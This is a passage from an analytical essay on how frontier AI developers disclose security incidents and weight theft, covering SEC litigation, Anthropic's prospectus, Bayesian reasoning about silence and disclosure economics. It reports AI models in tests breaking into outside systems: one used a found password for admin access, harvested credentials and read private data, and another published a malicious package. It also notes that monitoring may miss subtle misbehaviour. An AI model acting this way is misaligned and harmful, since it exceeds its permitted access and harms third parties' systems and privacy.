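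In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds but let the claim about the Security Statement continue. He had to assume at that stage that the SEC's factual allegations were true, and he found that, if they were, the company's specific statements about passwords and access controls were misleading. He dismissed the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts because they praised the company's security in terms too general for an investor to rely on. He also dismissed the claims about the company's first report of the attack and about its warnings to investors, which had described the danger of hacking in strong enough language.

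No court decided whether the Security Statement was false. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped what remained of the case without obtaining a penalty, and said that its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The 2024 ruling is therefore one trial judge's preliminary view and doesn't bind other courts. The SEC's decision to drop the case suggests that a developer has less to fear from the agency than it did in 2023, though shareholders can still bring their own suits.

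The ruling gives companies whose lawyers review their security pages good reason to prefer vague statements, which tell outsiders the least. A statement such as "two people must approve any access to our models" is specific enough to sue over, while a promise to be "leveling up across the board" probably isn't. When Anthropic went from attesting that it met a standard to saying it hoped and expected to meet a goal, its claims became legally safer as well as more modest, whatever its reasons for the change.

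### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public has much less freedom to stay vague. Under the US Securities Act, investors can sue if a registration statement, which contains the prospectus, omits a material fact that was required or was needed to keep the rest from misleading them. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. Anthropic confidentially submitted a first draft of its registration statement to the SEC on 1 June, and the public version followed on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026).

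The most useful security disclosure in the prospectus is that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen protection against the theft of weights and other intellectual property. None of the reporting rules above would have required Anthropic to disclose this, because a delay isn't an incident. It belongs in a prospectus because such pauses can postpone revenue and let competitors get ahead. According to NDTV, Anthropic warned of both risks in the same document.

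On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced a delay, which Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* puts at six weeks or more. It is unclear whether the prospectus refers to the same delay. If so, investors who read the prospectus knew five weeks before everyone else. If not, Anthropic has put off training twice to protect its weights. Either way, the prospectus, as reported, shows that Anthropic thought its protection needed to improve before it trained the next model. It does not identify the weakness, and the company's security pages disclosed neither the weakness nor the need for improvement.

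The prospectus also describes four models that had got out of their tests and into other organisations' systems. The Reuters report carried by NDTV called these failures "previously undisclosed". They were not. The details match the four cases that Anthropic had already published, three of them on 30 July in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and the fourth on 9 September:

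- The number of models is the same, and so is the cause, a partner's misconfigured test environment.
- The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, the range Anthropic had given in September.
- In the example that the press took from the prospectus, an early model faced an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's private information. Muncaster had reported exactly this sequence on 10 September, about an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

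So securities law produced no new information about the test incidents, at least in the passages reported, although it did make them known to people who don't read Anthropic's research posts. The example is also mild. In September, Anthropic had said it was most concerned by the case in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, but it had not yet examined the Opus 4.6 case in the same depth.

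In the prospectus, Anthropic repeated its September finding that there was no evidence of the models trying to evade oversight. That finding came from its own investigation, and METR had probably not yet finished its independent one. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged in the prospectus that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external use of its models and may miss subtle misbehaviour. This acknowledgement makes the finding look less solid, and it helps investors judge how much weight to give every statement that the company has found no evidence of something.

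### Ninety-three pages of things that could go wrong

These disclosures are part of a long list of risks. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages are about risk, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's equivalent document. The warnings range from losing key staff to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Anthropic acknowledges this last worry exists even "within our organization". CBS News lists security warnings that hostile agents might take jobs at Anthropic under false identities and that outsiders might pressure employees into handing over secrets.

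Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told the Associated Press that such lists are a strength of American markets because they show people clearly what they are risking. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, called documents of this type "mostly repetitious boilerplate", though he added that the important parts still matter. Both have a point. Reporters found the training delay on the day the prospectus came out, so its length did not hide the delay. But Reuters mistook an already published incident for a new one, and an ordinary investor is even less likely to recognize which of several hundred warnings contains new information.

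The law encourages long risk warnings. Strong warnings helped SolarWinds defeat part of the SEC's case, which gives companies a reason to warn of every risk they can. But a company may not describe something as a mere possibility when it knows it has already happened. In March 2018, Alphabet found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' data. The next month it told investors that its risks had not materially changed, and the flaw became public only that October, when the Wall Street Journal reported it. A federal appeals court let the shareholders' suit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. In 2024 the IT company Unisys paid the SEC $4 million for describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew that intruders had taken gigabytes of its data.

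That limit gives readers of Anthropic's prospectus some assurance. If the company knew of a theft of weights and described theft only as a possibility, it would be taking a very large legal risk. This assurance does not cover a theft that Anthropic had not detected or that its lawyers judged immaterial.

The list's warning that states might steal a developer's models doesn't help an investor tell excellent security from terrible security, because a developer with either could print it. Statements about what has happened can help, such as those reporting a month's delay, a password found and used, or monitoring with known gaps. Judging by the press accounts, these take up very little of the 93 pages.

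## What silence and "no evidence of theft" are worth

Outsiders usually either hear nothing about thefts from a frontier developer or hear from the company that it has found no evidence of one. Either should make a theft seem less likely. How much less likely depends on whether the company would have noticed a theft and whether the public would then have heard about it.

### The arithmetic of silence

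Let p be the chance, before any news, that a developer suffers a serious theft in a given year. The detection probability, d, is the chance that the developer learns of a theft, whether it detects the theft or is told of it. The publication probability, r, is the chance that a theft it knows about becomes public, through the company or anyone else. Assume that nobody reports a theft that didn't happen.

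The public hears of a theft with probability d × r, so a theft stays out of the news with probability 1 − dr. If there was no theft, silence is certain. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

Chance of theft given silence = p(1 − dr) / (p(1 − dr) + 1 − p)

Suppose a developer's yearly chance of suffering a theft (p) is 0.2, the chance that it detects the theft (d) is 0.5, and the chance that a detected theft becomes public (r) is 0.3. Among 1,000 developers, 200 would suffer a theft in a year, 100 of those would detect it, and 30 of the detected thefts would become public. The public would hear nothing about the other 970 developers, of which 170, or 17.5 per cent, had a theft. A year without bad news would therefore lower an outsider's estimate of the chance of theft only from 20 to 17.5 per cent. Of the 170 developers with hidden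 thefts, 100 would not know about the theft and 70 would.

If d and r are both 0.9, silence is much more informative. The victims notice 180 of the 200 thefts and 162 become public, so 38 of the 838 silent developers, about 4.5 per cent, had a theft.

These inputs are illustrative, not estimates for any company. The starting chance of a theft matters as much as the chances of detection and publication. Under the weaker detection and publication of the first example, someone who thinks that only 2 per cent of developers suffer a serious theft in a year should put the chance at 1.7 per cent after hearing nothing. That person can be fairly relaxed because the starting chance was low, and the silence adds little reassurance.

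### An honest denial

A developer that honestly says "we have found no evidence of theft" tells outsiders more than a silent one does, because the statement rules out the 70 cases in which the company knew of a theft and kept quiet. In the formula, this is the same as setting r to 1. With d at 0.5, 900 of the 1,000 developers could honestly make the statement, and 100 of them would have had a theft without knowing it. The chance of theft therefore falls from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent.

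| What the outsider hears | d | r | Chance of a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (the starting point) | – | – | 20% |
| Silence | 0.5 | 0.3 | 17.5% |
| Silence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| Honest "no evidence" | 0.1 | 1 | 18.4% |
| Honest "no evidence" | 0.5 | 1 | 11.1% |
| Honest "no evidence" | 0.9 | 1 | 2.4% |

The companies in the last three rows all truthfully make the same denial. It is nearly worthless from the first company but quite reassuring from the third, and an outsider who doesn't know d can't tell these companies apart. A developer that wants to keep making this denial also has a small incentive not to look too hard for theft.

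For a denial to count as "honest", it must also reflect what staff across the company know. Before the Hugging Face attack, some of OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs that its leaders did not understand. In a similar situation, a spokesperson can sincerely deny a theft that a colleague has partly noticed, which makes the denial weaker evidence than the table suggests.

A refusal to answer can also be informative. If a developer normally denies thefts when asked, an outsider should become more suspicious when it declines to comment. A company that never comments on security avoids raising suspicion this way, but it also can't reassure outsiders with a true denial.

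### How victims find out

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigates break-ins for companies that hire it. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks it investigated in 2025. The victim was the first to find signs of the intrusion in 52 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent the year before. An outside organisation told the victim in 34 per cent of cases, and the attackers did in 14 per cent.

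Attackers who announce themselves usually want a ransom. In 44 per cent of ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the attack from the attackers. Someone who has copied a model's weights to use them has no reason to tell the developer, which would have to rely on its own monitoring or a tip to discover the theft.

The 52 per cent can't be used as a value for d. Every case in the report is an intrusion that somebody found, so thefts that nobody noticed are missing, which makes victims look more alert than they are. Break-ins that a company caught and handled without hiring Mandiant are also missing, which makes victims look less alert. None of the published figures is specific to frontier developers, although Kutscher (2026) notes in *M-Trends 2026*, Google's announcement of the report, that high tech was the sector attackers targeted most.

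Figures on dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends inside a network before somebody notices, are more useful here. The median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11, but it was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. Those are the cases most like the thefts that frontier developers worry about. Half of the espionage that victims *did* discover had gone on for four months or more, so a developer's denial in December is weak evidence that nothing was stolen in October. Silence about a given year should become more reassuring as the years pass, since any theft has had longer to come to light.

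Mandiant also describes BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden way back into a network) that attackers install on equipment that can't run standard monitoring software. Intruders using it stayed for 393 days on average, while companies commonly keep logs for only 90. By the time a company finds the backdoor, the records of the first ten months or so may no longer exist. Some attackers also delete logs. The company could then truthfully report no evidence that anyone copied files in those months, even though it couldn't rule this out. Mandiant warns that a victim in this position may have to assume the worst and disclose it. A denial is therefore worth more if the developer also states which systems it examined and how far back its records go.

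Keeping records isn't enough by itself, either, as Anthropic's unread records of its models' break-ins showed.

### Why silence ought to give bad news away

Economists have a well-known argument that r should be close to 1 even without a law. If customers prefer secure suppliers, a company with a clean record gains by publishing it, which puts pressure on all the others.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the idea with a seller of apples who may say as little as he likes but can't lie. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that he has counted them. If he says there are at least six, they conclude that there are exactly six, because if there were seven, he would have said at least seven. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty.

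The same reasoning applies to security. Suppose three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, suffered zero, one and three thefts respectively last year. Each knows its own number and can prove it. Customers know the three numbers but not which developer each belongs to.

1. If all three stay silent, customers assume the average for each, which is one and a third. Alder does better by proving that it had none.
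2. Customers now know that a silent developer had either one theft or three, an average of two. Birch does better by admitting to one.
3. Only Cedar is left, so customers know that it had three. It gains nothing by staying silent.

Economists call this unravelling. If it happened among frontier developers, outsiders would hear about every theft a developer noticed. Silence would then be as strong evidence as an honest denial, and the 17.5 per cent in the first example would fall to 11 per cent.

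Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts to show a buyer. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman shows everything. Milgrom noted that this requires the buyer to be able, in effect, to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He mentioned, but did not work out, a version in which the buyer can't tell how many facts the salesman has.

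### Two ways the argument fails

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines the case where investors can't be sure that a manager has any news to withhold. To extend the example of the three developers to this case, suppose there are now six, two with each record. One of each pair has never looked properly and doesn't know its own number, and customers can't tell which developers have looked.

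The three developers that haven't looked for thefts have nothing to announce. Of the three that have looked, the one with no thefts and the one with a single theft disclose their records, and the one with three stays silent. The three that haven't looked had four thefts between them, so the four silent developers had seven in total, and customers assume 1.75 for each. The developer with three thefts therefore benefits from staying silent, while the one with a single theft is still better off disclosing it. The worst news stays hidden even though no developer has lied and the customers have reasoned correctly.

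The other obstacle is cost. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, pair Dye's model with an earlier one, Robert Verrecchia's from 1983, in which disclosing is costly. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar all know their records, and any announcement loses a company as much business as being blamed for 1.2 extra thefts. Alder still discloses. Birch would only improve its reputation from two thefts to one, which wouldn't make up for the lost business, so it stays silent with Cedar. Customers correctly treat silence as bad news, but they can't tell which of the two silent companies had more thefts.

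### What listed companies did

Accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne tested whether companies hide the worse attacks, as Dye's model predicts. They collected 276 cyberattacks on 156 companies listed in the United States between 2010 and 2015 and sorted them by how investors found out. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. In 47 cases, the company had known for at least two days and said nothing until an outsider revealed the attack. In the other 86 cases, outsiders discovered the attack and the company called it immaterial or did not respond.

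*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), the researchers' summary of their own study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent in the month after a company disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6 per cent in the month after an outsider exposed one that the company had withheld. The researchers conclude that companies withhold the more severe attacks.

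That is probably right, though the share prices don't prove it, because investors may also have been punishing the companies for hiding something. A severity index that doesn't depend on share prices averaged 4.9 out of 10 for withheld attacks and 4.3 for disclosed ones. This fits, but the difference is small and could plausibly be chance. Relative to company size, the companies' own damage estimates were about three times as high for withheld attacks, but only 32 of the attacks in the two groups had such an estimate.

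The researchers also estimated how strongly investors must suspect a company of hiding an attack before its manager discloses it. In Dye's model, admitting an attack costs the company the damage from that attack. Staying silent costs it the average damage of hidden attacks multiplied by the probability, in investors' eyes, that it is hiding one. A manager is indifferent when the two costs are equal, so dividing the damage at this break-even point by the average damage of hidden attacks gives the probability. The researchers assumed that disclosed losses were spread evenly between zero and the break-even point, which puts that point at twice the average disclosed loss, or 1.44 per cent. Dividing this by the average hidden damage of 3.56 per cent gives a probability of 40 per cent. Without the assumption of an even spread, they could say only that the probability was at least 20 per cent.

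In the first worked example, 70 of the 970 silent developers, about 7 per cent, were hiding a theft they knew about. If frontier developers behave like the companies in this study, that much suspicion would not be nearly enough to make them disclose a theft. The comparison is rough because it relies on decade-old share prices and the model's assumptions, but it suggests that public suspicion alone won't bring r close to 1.

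The study can't be used to estimate r, because every attack in it eventually became public. The summary compares the roughly 300 attacks that listed companies disclosed with more than 20,000 breaches in the American private sector, but most of that sector isn't listed. The researchers made a closer comparison to check their sample, using security firms' largely anonymous records of breaches the firms had investigated. About 38 per cent of the breaches in the information industry were publicly known, roughly eight times the average for all industries. Using 0.38 for r in the first example lowers the chance of theft only from 17.5 to 16.8 per cent. The breach figures include thefts of customer data, which companies often have to report by law, so the share of research-secret thefts that become public could well be lower.

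The law did seem to make a difference. Companies incorporated in states that require them to notify the attorney general of certain breaches withheld 12 per cent of attacks, compared with 19 per cent elsewhere, though the first group contained only 51 attacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) later found significant insider trading around the withheld attacks, and less where state law clearly required a report. People who trade on news think it matters, so the trading is a reason to doubt some of the companies that stayed silent on the ground that an attack didn't matter.

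### Which condition fits AI developers

Frontier developers face both obstacles, but Dye's fits them better. Outsiders don't know how thoroughly a developer has searched for thefts or whether it has found any. In early 2023, nobody outside OpenAI had a particular reason to think the company was withholding news of a break-in, so its silence did it no harm.

Unravelling also has trouble starting in this industry, because even the best company, Alder, can't prove that nobody has copied its research. A seller can prove how many apples are in a box by opening it, but a developer can only say that it has found no theft, which is worth little unless outsiders know something about d. If Alder can't set itself apart, customers have no reason to think worse of the others for saying nothing.

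Disclosure also has real costs, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's summary gives litigation as the probable true reason for most corporate silence about cyberattacks. But these costs are much lower for a confidential report to the FBI or a regulator, so they explain silence towards the public better than silence towards officials. If cost were the only reason for silence, outsiders could still treat silence as bad news, but they can't safely do so when a developer may have nothing to tell. Both models also assume that the audience draws the right conclusion from silence. *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, a study of companies' earnings forecasts, finds that companies feel less pressure to disclose when investors interpret silence too favourably.

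*Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, showed that companies disclose more as investors become more likely to learn whether the companies have any news. This may help explain why OpenAI so quickly announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, which the victim had already made public.

Silence is also stronger evidence against theft for some assets than for others. Suppose a developer notices half of all thefts of customer data, and breach-notification laws make 90 per cent of those public. Hearing nothing then lowers a 20 per cent chance of theft to about 12 per cent. Unpublished training methods are easier to copy unnoticed, and no law clearly requires a private developer to report their theft. If the developer notices 30 per cent of such thefts and 10 per cent of those become public, hearing nothing lowers the chance from 20 per cent to only 19.5 per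 cent.

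## Does disclosure practice sustain unwarranted confidence?

An outsider who applied the formula for silence would take little comfort from a year without bad news. Critics of the developers' disclosure practice worry that real outsiders take a good deal more, and make worse decisions because of it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Outsiders rely largely on what developers say about their own security.
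2. What developers say, and which incidents they disclose, makes their security look better than their own records would.
3. The people who hear this don't discount it enough.
4. The confidence they are left with changes what they decide, for instance by making partial protection seem sufficient.

If all four are true, disclosure practice leaves people more confident in the developers' security than the evidence justifies and leads them to accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

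The argument does not require that anyone lie or that any developer have bad security. Confidence in security that hasn't been checked is unwarranted even if the security is good. The argument depends most on the third premise, because a one-sided source does little harm to readers who correct for it.

### Who has other sources

Independent assessments of the developers' security often rely on the same few incidents, already reported in newspapers. attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the security of frontier companies at roughly RAND's level 3. Its examples of lapses include the theft from OpenAI's forum and the unauthorised use of Mythos in April 2026. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* also cites the forum breach, along with the charges against a former Google employee.

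Insurers may not know more, even though they often examine a company's defences before covering it. According to CBS News, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the insurance industry has never had to write policies for AI-related risks and may lack the capacity or expertise to do so.

Government officials are the most serious exception. An intelligence service that watches a foreign state's hackers may see them receive stolen material, and so learn of a theft before the victim does. British and American officials also test frontier models under agreements with the developers, which gives them access that no customer has.

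Those tests, however, can show that a model writes excellent malware without showing who could copy its weights. The think tank AIPI (2026) told poll respondents that the American tests check whether models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks or other dangerous uses. A poll question is weak evidence of a government programme's scope, but this one describes the usual purpose of such tests.

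Intelligence agencies also know only about what they happen to detect. Australia has capable intelligence services, but its government still learned from OpenAI, 84 days late, that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government portal. Even when an agency knows of a theft, it usually can't tell customers, investors or most legislators.

A favourable outside review of one section of a developer's report is no guarantee for the rest. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger of AI systems taking over AI research. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, but thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. This correction is useful, and METR expected Anthropic to change the report. But the section was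 not about theft, and the same Risk Report did not mention the contractors' platforms where Anthropic's bioweapons filters were off at the time.

### Admissions and omissions

A statement favours a developer if it would give someone who believed it and knew nothing else a better opinion of the company's security than the internal records would. By that measure, Sam Altman's 2023 testimony favoured OpenAI because he described controls against copying data but did not mention the forum breach. OpenAI's first post about the Hugging Face attack also favoured the company because it omitted the warnings its staff had seen in May and June.

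Anthropic's wording in May 2025 is a milder case. When it announced its ASL-3 standards, Anthropic called them suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". The previous week, it had added a footnote to its policy excluding sophisticated insiders, where the policy had until then excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's record of changes lists this as a "minor revision". The company therefore used "sophisticated" both for attackers it said it could stop and for others it no longer promised to stop, and far more people will have read the announcement than the footnote.

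The newsletter ailabwatch criticizes Google DeepMind on different grounds. By its account, the company ties its planned security to how much AI research its models can do, recommending roughly RAND's level 4 once humans are more or less out of the research process and about level 3 slightly before that. The newsletter objects that DeepMind gives no details that would make the plan credible, provides no way to hold the company to it, and repeatedly calls the measures recommendations.

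The trouble for the second premise is that developers also volunteer things that make them look bad. Anthropic has done this often:

- In the report that accompanied the ASL-3 standards, Anthropic wrote that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".
- In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) said that stronger safeguards might prove "outright impossible" for one company to put in place alone. It quoted RAND's judgement that stopping the top operations of the most capable states is "currently not possible".
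- In August it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).
- The same August report revealed that the route by which contractors had reached its models stayed open for several weeks. Mythos Preview was within reach for about two of them, without filters that blocked biological requests, Constantin reports.

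Anthropic has also proposed a legal definition of a critical safety incident that is less favourable to itself than the existing one, which a company concerned only with its image would be unlikely to do. Its June 2026 policy framework counts any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident (Anthropic, 2026), whereas California's SB 53 counts such copying only if it results in death or injury.

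However, the admissions about state attackers hurt Anthropic's reputation less than they might seem to, because they apply equally to its rivals. In its February post, Anthropic also cited the impossibility of stopping top states as one reason for replacing some of its commitments with "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets. It deserves some credit for rejecting the alternative of defining its higher levels so loosely that it would easily meet them. Still, a company that says it could not stop a major intelligence service is telling readers about the world's attackers, and it would find it much harder to disclose that one had broken in.

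Admissions of actual incidents are therefore the better test, and the record on those is mixed. Anthropic searched for break-ins by its own models and published them, but the public first heard of the unauthorised access to Mythos from Bloomberg. OpenAI never volunteered the forum breach. Zvi Mowshowitz is sceptical of even Anthropic's most candid long document. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* he writes that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" for investors, although he is referring to AI's dangers in general, not the theft of weights.

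### How people read silence

The third premise has been the subject of careful experiments, though none with AI companies. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had volunteers play a simple game in pairs:

1. A computer draws a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and shows it to one player, the sender.
2. The sender either shows the number to the other player, the receiver, or stays silent. Lying is impossible.
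3. The receiver guesses the number. Receivers earn more the closer they get, and senders earn more the higher the receiver guesses.

If everybody reasoned perfectly, the game would unravel like the example of the three developers, until silence could only mean a 1.

In the experiment, senders showed good numbers and hid bad ones, and they hid more when they expected receivers to guess generously. Those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were too trusting because they had mistaken beliefs about what silence meant. When the researchers asked them about those beliefs, their answers largely matched their guesses.

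A hypothetical round shows why such trust sustains itself. Suppose senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent and everyone else reports, so the average hidden number is 1.5. If receivers guess 2.5 when a sender is silent, the sender with a 2 gains by hiding it, and the sender with a 1 gains even more. If receivers guessed 1.5 instead, the sender with a 2 would report it.

Moviegoers seem to make a similar mistake with their own money. American studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first, and such films tend to be worse than average. In a 2012 study of 1,303 widely released films, the economists Brown, Camerer and Lovallo reported that withholding a film from critics was associated with roughly 10 to 30 per cent more American box office revenue, after allowing for other differences. Audiences tended to be disappointed by these films.

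Jin and colleagues' experiments are less relevant to AI because outsiders don't know whether a developer has found a theft. Receivers in the game knew that the sender had a number, so they should have treated silence as bad news. Outsiders may be right to change their minds very little when a developer says nothing. Their likely mistake would be to treat silence as good news, which the experiments did not test. That mistake is closely related to the receivers' mistake, since in both cases people forget to ask why they have heard nothing, but the experiments are evidence about it only by analogy.

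The second difference makes things worse for outsiders. Jin and colleagues found the excess trust among players who did not get repeated feedback. A player who sees the hidden number after every round can learn what silence usually means. Outsiders waited about fifteen months to learn what OpenAI had kept quiet about in April 2023, and they never learn about a theft that nobody notices. A VoxEU article on these experiments suggests that policymakers help customers "understand the sound of silence". For AI security, somebody would first have to collect cases for people to learn from.

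Security professionals may do better than volunteers in a laboratory. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, reporting for Bloomberg, asked security experts about three break-ins by Anthropic's models just after the company disclosed them. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expected many in the field to see them as sloppy. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, said Anthropic and OpenAI were negligent in not detecting their own models' attacks at first. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, made a point that people miss, according to the third premise: "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them." He concluded that nobody knows how common such attacks are.

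These experts clearly weren't trusting the companies' claims without question. But they were responding to bad news at a journalist's request. Their comments don't show how worried they had been in June, when the same break-ins had already happened but nobody had announced them.

### A public that already distrusts AI companies

Surveys of the American public give some reason to doubt that people are too confident in AI companies. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27 per cent of adults trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. Among those under 30, the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 per cent. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports that in Anthropic's own survey, only 15 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

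The distrust varies by region and by how often people use AI. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust (the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who don't) in the United States over a year. But in Africa, South America and Asia, net trust averaged about 50 points above zero, and trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rose in nearly every country surveyed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise reports more scepticism in North America and Europe than in Southeast Asia, where people also have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI. In an August 2026 Just Capital poll of 1,000 American adults, 18 per cent of all respondents and 29 per cent of daily users chose an industry coalition to oversee AI.

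A bigger problem is that none of these surveys measures how likely respondents think it is that someone has stolen a developer's model. People can distrust a company's motives and still assume that it keeps its secrets well. MacKenzie, in *Poll*, reports that 76 per cent of American voters think foreign actors will probably use AI to harm the United States, but voters could believe that without any view on where those actors would get the AI.

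The closest evidence on this question comes from business customers. Futurum Group surveyed 820 people who choose AI products for their companies, and 53 per cent named privacy and security among the main obstacles to adopting them, so these buyers are hardly complacent. But they may be thinking mostly of their own data, the one asset whose theft a developer would probably have to tell them about.

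The public may be better described as confused than as overconfident. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026) tested how non-experts react to explanations of trusted execution environments, hardware designed to keep data inaccessible even to whoever runs the computer. The most common reason participants gave for why data might be unsafe, in 42 responses, was breaches they had experienced or heard about. In another 25 responses, participants felt safe because they thought the data would be too dull to interest an attacker, which has nothing to do with the hardware. People who reason this way could trust one company too much and another too little, depending on what they had last read.

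This view is probably right about the American public, and it weakens the argument as a claim about most people. But officials, fund managers, corporate buyers and directors decide whether to license a developer, invest in it or let it train the next model, and the surveys here don't measure how secure these groups think the developers are.

### Whether feeling safe makes people careless

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when one feels better protected. It can cancel some or, in extreme cases, all of a safety measure's benefit. The fourth premise does not require the protection to be real, because people respond to what they believe.

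In one of the best-measured cases, a Munich taxi company in the 1980s fitted some of its cabs with anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, and left otherwise identical cabs without them. Biehl and his colleagues followed the fleet for three years and 747 accidents. The cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference could have been chance. Observers who posed as passengers, and did not know which brakes a cab had, rated the driving on 113 trips. Drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and had more near-misses. They had apparently responded to the better brakes by driving faster or more roughly.

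Seat belts gave a different result. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied data on belt use across the American states from 1983 to 1997, and reported in 2003 that belts saved lives, though fewer than the government had estimated. They found no significant sign that belts made drivers more careless. If belts had that effect, laws that increased belt use should have led to more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, whom a driver's belt doesn't protect.

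A driver can feel anti-lock brakes working, whereas a seat belt makes no difference to how the car handles. This may explain why drivers take more risks with anti-lock brakes than with seat belts. It suggests that people take more risks when they notice a protection and can use it to get something they want, such as a quicker journey. A developer's executives fit that description, because better security (or a belief in it) lets them train and release a more dangerous model sooner. Officials who would like to avoid regulating a valuable industry fit it too. Members of the public who feel reassured have very few ways to act on it.

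Direct evidence from AI is scarce, and what exists concerns other kinds of risk. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 programmers working with AI assistants. Most said they didn't fully trust the assistants with security, and they typically rated their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10. None mentioned security in their first instructions, and only two spotted security problems that nobody had pointed out. The programmers paid little attention to security despite their limited confidence in the assistants, so their behaviour is not an example of risk compensation.

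It also raises a difficulty for the fourth premise, because confidence may not make people careless if distrustful people are no more careful. Other surveys suggest the same about ordinary users. Morning Consult found that reported use of AI kept rising while trust in most American brands fell. *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public*, a survey by the marketing site Exploding Topics, found that 63 per cent of users feared a data breach, but only 28 per cent said they would use AI less after learning of existing privacy dangers.

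The better evidence comes from senators, who have more power. Those who sent Altman written questions in 2023 did not ask about breaches, but five senators wrote to OpenAI about theft within weeks of the New York Times story on the forum breach. Other things had also changed by then, including the employees' open letter about risks, and a letter from senators has much less force than a law. But senators could have asked the same questions more than a year earlier if they had known about the breach.

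Anthropic's decision to delay training while it improved its protection against theft is a stronger example, though in the opposite direction. Anthropic delayed a frontier model by six weeks because it believed its security was too weak, so a developer that mistakenly believed its security was strong enough could presumably go ahead with one. This is an inference from one case, and Anthropic had access to its own records, while outsiders would have had to make the same judgement from its web pages.

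### Whether fuller disclosure would make things worse

Even if the argument is sound, fuller disclosure might be harmful. Companies have a strong reason to keep the details of their defences secret, but a much weaker one to withhold the date of an old intrusion, the kind of asset taken and whom they told. Those facts would help outsiders estimate how often thefts happen and how long they go unnoticed, and would be little help to a thief.

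Companies also redact for other reasons. Anthropic says it may have to remove parts of its Risk Reports to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. Of these reasons, public safety most clearly covers information that would help an attacker. Protecting intellectual property is legitimate but mainly serves the company.

Disclosure can also give people false comfort. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed this in a 2005 experiment in which volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar. The volunteers saw the jar only briefly from a distance, and got advice from people who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they inflated their suggestions further, from about $20 on average to about $24, apparently because disclosure made them feel freer to exaggerate. The volunteers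 knew about the conflict of interest but did not discount the advice enough, and their estimates were worse than when the conflict was not disclosed.

A developer that has openly said it can't stop the best state hackers might feel similarly free to be optimistic about stopping other attackers, and its readers might trust it more for its frankness. But candour can also reduce trust. In the study of trusted execution environments, five participants were put off by a remark that researchers were still looking for new ways to verify the program, which one of them took to mean that there were "still bugs". A company reading those responses might leave such remarks out.

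Both results concern general statements, one about a conflict of interest and the other about an open question, which people have to translate into a number themselves. A specific fact, such as a company taking eight days to notice an attack, requires less interpretation. The danger of false comfort is a good reason to disclose such facts rather than more general admissions of imperfection, but it doesn't justify saying nothing, because silence can also give false comfort.

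### How well each premise stands

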